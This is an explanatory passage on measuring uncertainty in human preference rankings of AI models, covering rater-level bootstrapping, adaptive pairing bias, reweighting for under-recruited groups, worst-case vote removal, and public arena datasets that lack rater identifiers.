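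In *AmbiHTMLBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first in all 2,000 resamples of the pages. People had judged only 1,872 of the 10,000 scheduled comparisons, so the ranking used outcomes from a formula that combines the votes of five AI judges. The formula's weights came from the votes of 33 participants. The bootstrap holds those weights fixed, so the result shows that the choice of pages hardly affects which model comes first. A full bootstrap would redraw the participants, refit the formula and then redraw the pages. It would have to draw participants within each block of comparisons, because two of the study's eight blocks had only two participants each. If it drew from all 33 participants together, each of those two blocks would lose both participants in about 13% of resamples.

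### How much the choice of scheme matters

Pandita, Korn and colleagues compared several schemes on the same data in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). They used datasets in which people rated conversations or comments for safety, toxicity or offensiveness. From these they simulated studies with two AI systems, one that followed the human ratings and one with some of its ratings altered at random. They then calculated p-values for the difference between the systems. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the systems were equally good.

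In one dataset, 123 raters had each judged all 350 conversations, so Pandita and colleagues could draw raters and conversations separately, as in the pigeonhole bootstrap. With 5,000 ratings and 30% of the weaker system's ratings altered, the test for accuracy gave a p-value of 0.045. They also redrew the raters for each conversation, so that no rater's habits carried over from one conversation to the next. The p-value fell to 0.019, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

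The gap was larger in a dataset where the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. A significant difference in accuracy took only 500 ratings to detect when the simulation ignored the batches, but 2,500 when it kept them together. These studies used ratings of single texts. Pairwise choices cancel out a rater's general leniency, so the effect on a preference leaderboard should usually be smaller.

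### When earlier votes decide the next pair

WD, HiFiC and HUMAINE used earlier results to choose the pairs expected to be most informative. A redrawn rater keeps their original pairs, but in a real repeat of the study, different early votes would have led to different pairs. Aczel and colleagues therefore urge caution about their results for WD and HiFiC, and the same caution applies to HUMAINE.

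In an extreme version, suppose people are evenly split between a new chatbot, C, and an established one. The platform collects ten votes from ten people and drops C if it has won three or fewer. Otherwise it collects 90 more votes from other people. The platform drops C by chance in 17% of studies, recording a win rate of at most 30%. Over many repeats, C's recorded win rate averages 46% instead of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. But in the 83% of studies that reach 100 votes, a bootstrap gives a standard error of about 5 points, because none of its resamples drops C early. The bootstrap also doesn't correct the bias, because its resamples centre on the recorded win rate.

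The remedy is to simulate the schedule as well as the votes:

1. Fit a model to the real data, including the differences between raters.
2. Start an empty study and let the original pairing rule choose a pair.
3. Simulate a rater's vote on that pair from the fitted model.
4. Update the results that the pairing rule uses, and continue until the study would have stopped.
5. Fit the ranking, save it, and repeat the whole simulation many times.

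Researchers use simulations like this in comparative judgement, where teachers rank pupils' work by comparing pairs. Adaptive pairing can make such a ranking look more reliable than it is, and a simulation with known true scores shows by how much.

Simulated raters have only the habits that the model includes, whereas a rater-level resample keeps all the habits of real raters. If the model leaves out personal taste, the simulated rankings will vary too little. An analyst who is unsure of the model can run both methods and report the wider interval. Arena's correction for uneven pairing also helps, but it can't recover comparisons that the pairing rule never allowed.

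A schedule can also avoid the bias by balancing the number of votes regardless of which model is winning. *WorldJen*'s interface gave annotators the pairs with the fewest judgments first. Tang and colleagues assigned pairs without using any scores or preferences.

### People the study didn't recruit

Resampling can change the proportions of people in a dataset but can't add anyone new, which matters when groups disagree. In HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues found that chatbots shifted by an average of 2.8 ranks across age groups, in a list of 28. A study that recruited mostly younger people could therefore produce a stable ranking that older people would not share.

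For example, suppose 60% of younger people prefer A to B, and 60% of older people prefer B to A. The two groups are equally large in the population, so A and B are tied. A study recruits 800 younger people and 200 older ones, with one vote each. A wins 56% of the votes, with a standard error of 1.6 points, and comes out ahead in practically every resample. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same proportions would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias toward A.

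If the study recorded age, the analyst can fix this by counting each younger person as 0.625 of a vote and each older person as 2.5, which gives each group half the total weight. The bootstrap then draws 800 people from the younger group and 200 from the older one, so the group sizes and weights stay the same in every resample. A's share becomes 50%, and the standard error rises to 1.9 points because the result depends heavily on the 200 older people.

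Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the study recorded. For example, older people who join online studies may differ from other older people in ways that affect their preferences. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing entirely, but the analyst can still calculate how much that group could matter. If A wins 60% of the votes against B among the groups that took part, and the missing group is 10% of the population, A's share in the whole population is between 54% and 64%. A would therefore still lead even if everyone in the missing group preferred B. If A won only 52% of the votes, its share could fall to about 47%, which would put B ahead.

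Smaller studies often recruit raters from a narrow group. Tang and colleagues recruited theirs from the paper's authors and company employees. *WorldJen* used four experts, including a co-author, and three outsiders. Both studies hid the names of the systems, which reduces favouritism but doesn't make the raters typical of the public.

### The most damaging votes

A bootstrap shows what happens when the sample changes by chance. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few carefully chosen votes they would have to remove to change the leader. On Chatbot Arena data, removing two of about 57,000 votes (0.003%) was enough. On MT-Bench, it took roughly 90 of 3,355 comparisons (about 2.7%).

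The MT-Bench result is compatible with the bootstrap of Aczel and colleagues, in which the same item came first in all 10,000 resamples. A typical resample leaves out about 24 of the 65 raters, along with more than 1,200 comparisons. Those comparisons include votes both for and against the leader, so their effects largely cancel. Removing any of the 90 chosen votes, however, hurts the leader, and a random draw has almost no chance of leaving out exactly those votes while keeping the rest.

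On the Arena data, the two methods would probably agree, because two votes can erase only a tiny lead. If two chatbots met 1,000 times and one won two more comparisons than the other, its lead would be about 0.06 standard errors. The bootstrap would also show a near-tie, with that chatbot finishing ahead in only slightly more than half of resamples.

Resampling votes and removing them can lead to different conclusions about a ranking's stability when the dataset is very large. Suppose A leads B by 3,000 wins in a million direct comparisons. Chance typically changes the difference by about 1,000, so A leads by three standard errors and finishes ahead in 99.9% of resamples. Yet removing 3,000 of A's wins, or 0.3% of the votes, eliminates the lead. With only 100 comparisons, a lead of three standard errors is about 30 wins, or 30% of the votes. A ranking that depends on a small percentage of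 votes therefore isn't necessarily due to chance.

The worst case matters most when someone might be trying to change the ranking or when some votes may be faulty, because those votes would not be a random selection. Removing whole raters is often more useful here than removing single votes, since a dishonest or careless person usually affects many comparisons. When Yang and colleagues removed each lawyer in turn, the share of comparisons won by the better answer stayed between 66.1% and 67.5%. In *AmbiHTMLBench*, removing any one of the 33 participants left the human ranking of ten models unchanged.

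Checks that remove one rater at a time rule out a ranking that depends on one person, but they are much less strict than a bootstrap. As with the jackknife, the leader can stay first after every removal even if its lead is uncertain. For a stricter check, an analyst can add up the largest changes in the same direction to quickly estimate the worst effect of removing three or five people, then confirm the estimate with a full refit without them.

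### Datasets without rater IDs

None of the methods that draw raters is possible without knowing which votes came from the same person. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations often lack rater identifiers that stay the same from one judgment to the next. Public arena datasets vary:

| Dataset | Identifier |
|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 release of 33,000 conversations | Anonymized user ID |
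| Chatbot Arena, release of 57,477 votes | None |
| Arena, 2025 release of about 140,000 votes | Session ID |
| MT-Bench | Code for each judge |
| HUMAINE | None, only demographic details |
| *WorldJen* | Code for each annotator |

A session ID groups the votes from one visit. Redrawing sessions accounts for the similarity among those votes, but it treats someone who returns the next day as a new person. The intervals are likely to be too narrow for a site with many regular users, though better than those from redrawing single votes.

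Without any ID, an analyst can redraw blocks of time. Zilinskas and colleagues redrew whole weeks of compar:IA votes as an additional check. This keeps nearly all votes from a single visit together and captures changes in the kinds of people who visit. But a regular user votes in many different weeks, and the bootstrap treats each week's votes as if they came from a different person. Zilinskas and colleagues say that weekly blocks are not a substitute for grouping by user. An analyst can also use the correction described earlier to widen the intervals under several assumed correlations and see whether the leader stays ahead.

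The platform usually has better information, so it can redraw users privately and publish the intervals and top-1 shares, or publish cluster-robust intervals as CoArena does. Releasing IDs would let others check the results, but it risks privacy because a person who is anonymous in one conversation may be recognizable from fifty. Releasing the random weights from each resample instead would not solve this, because all of one person's votes would have the same sequence of weights and anyone could use it to link them. A platform that can't release IDs can still publish, for each item, the number of people who judged it and the duplication coefficient, so that readers can estimate how much wider the intervals should be.
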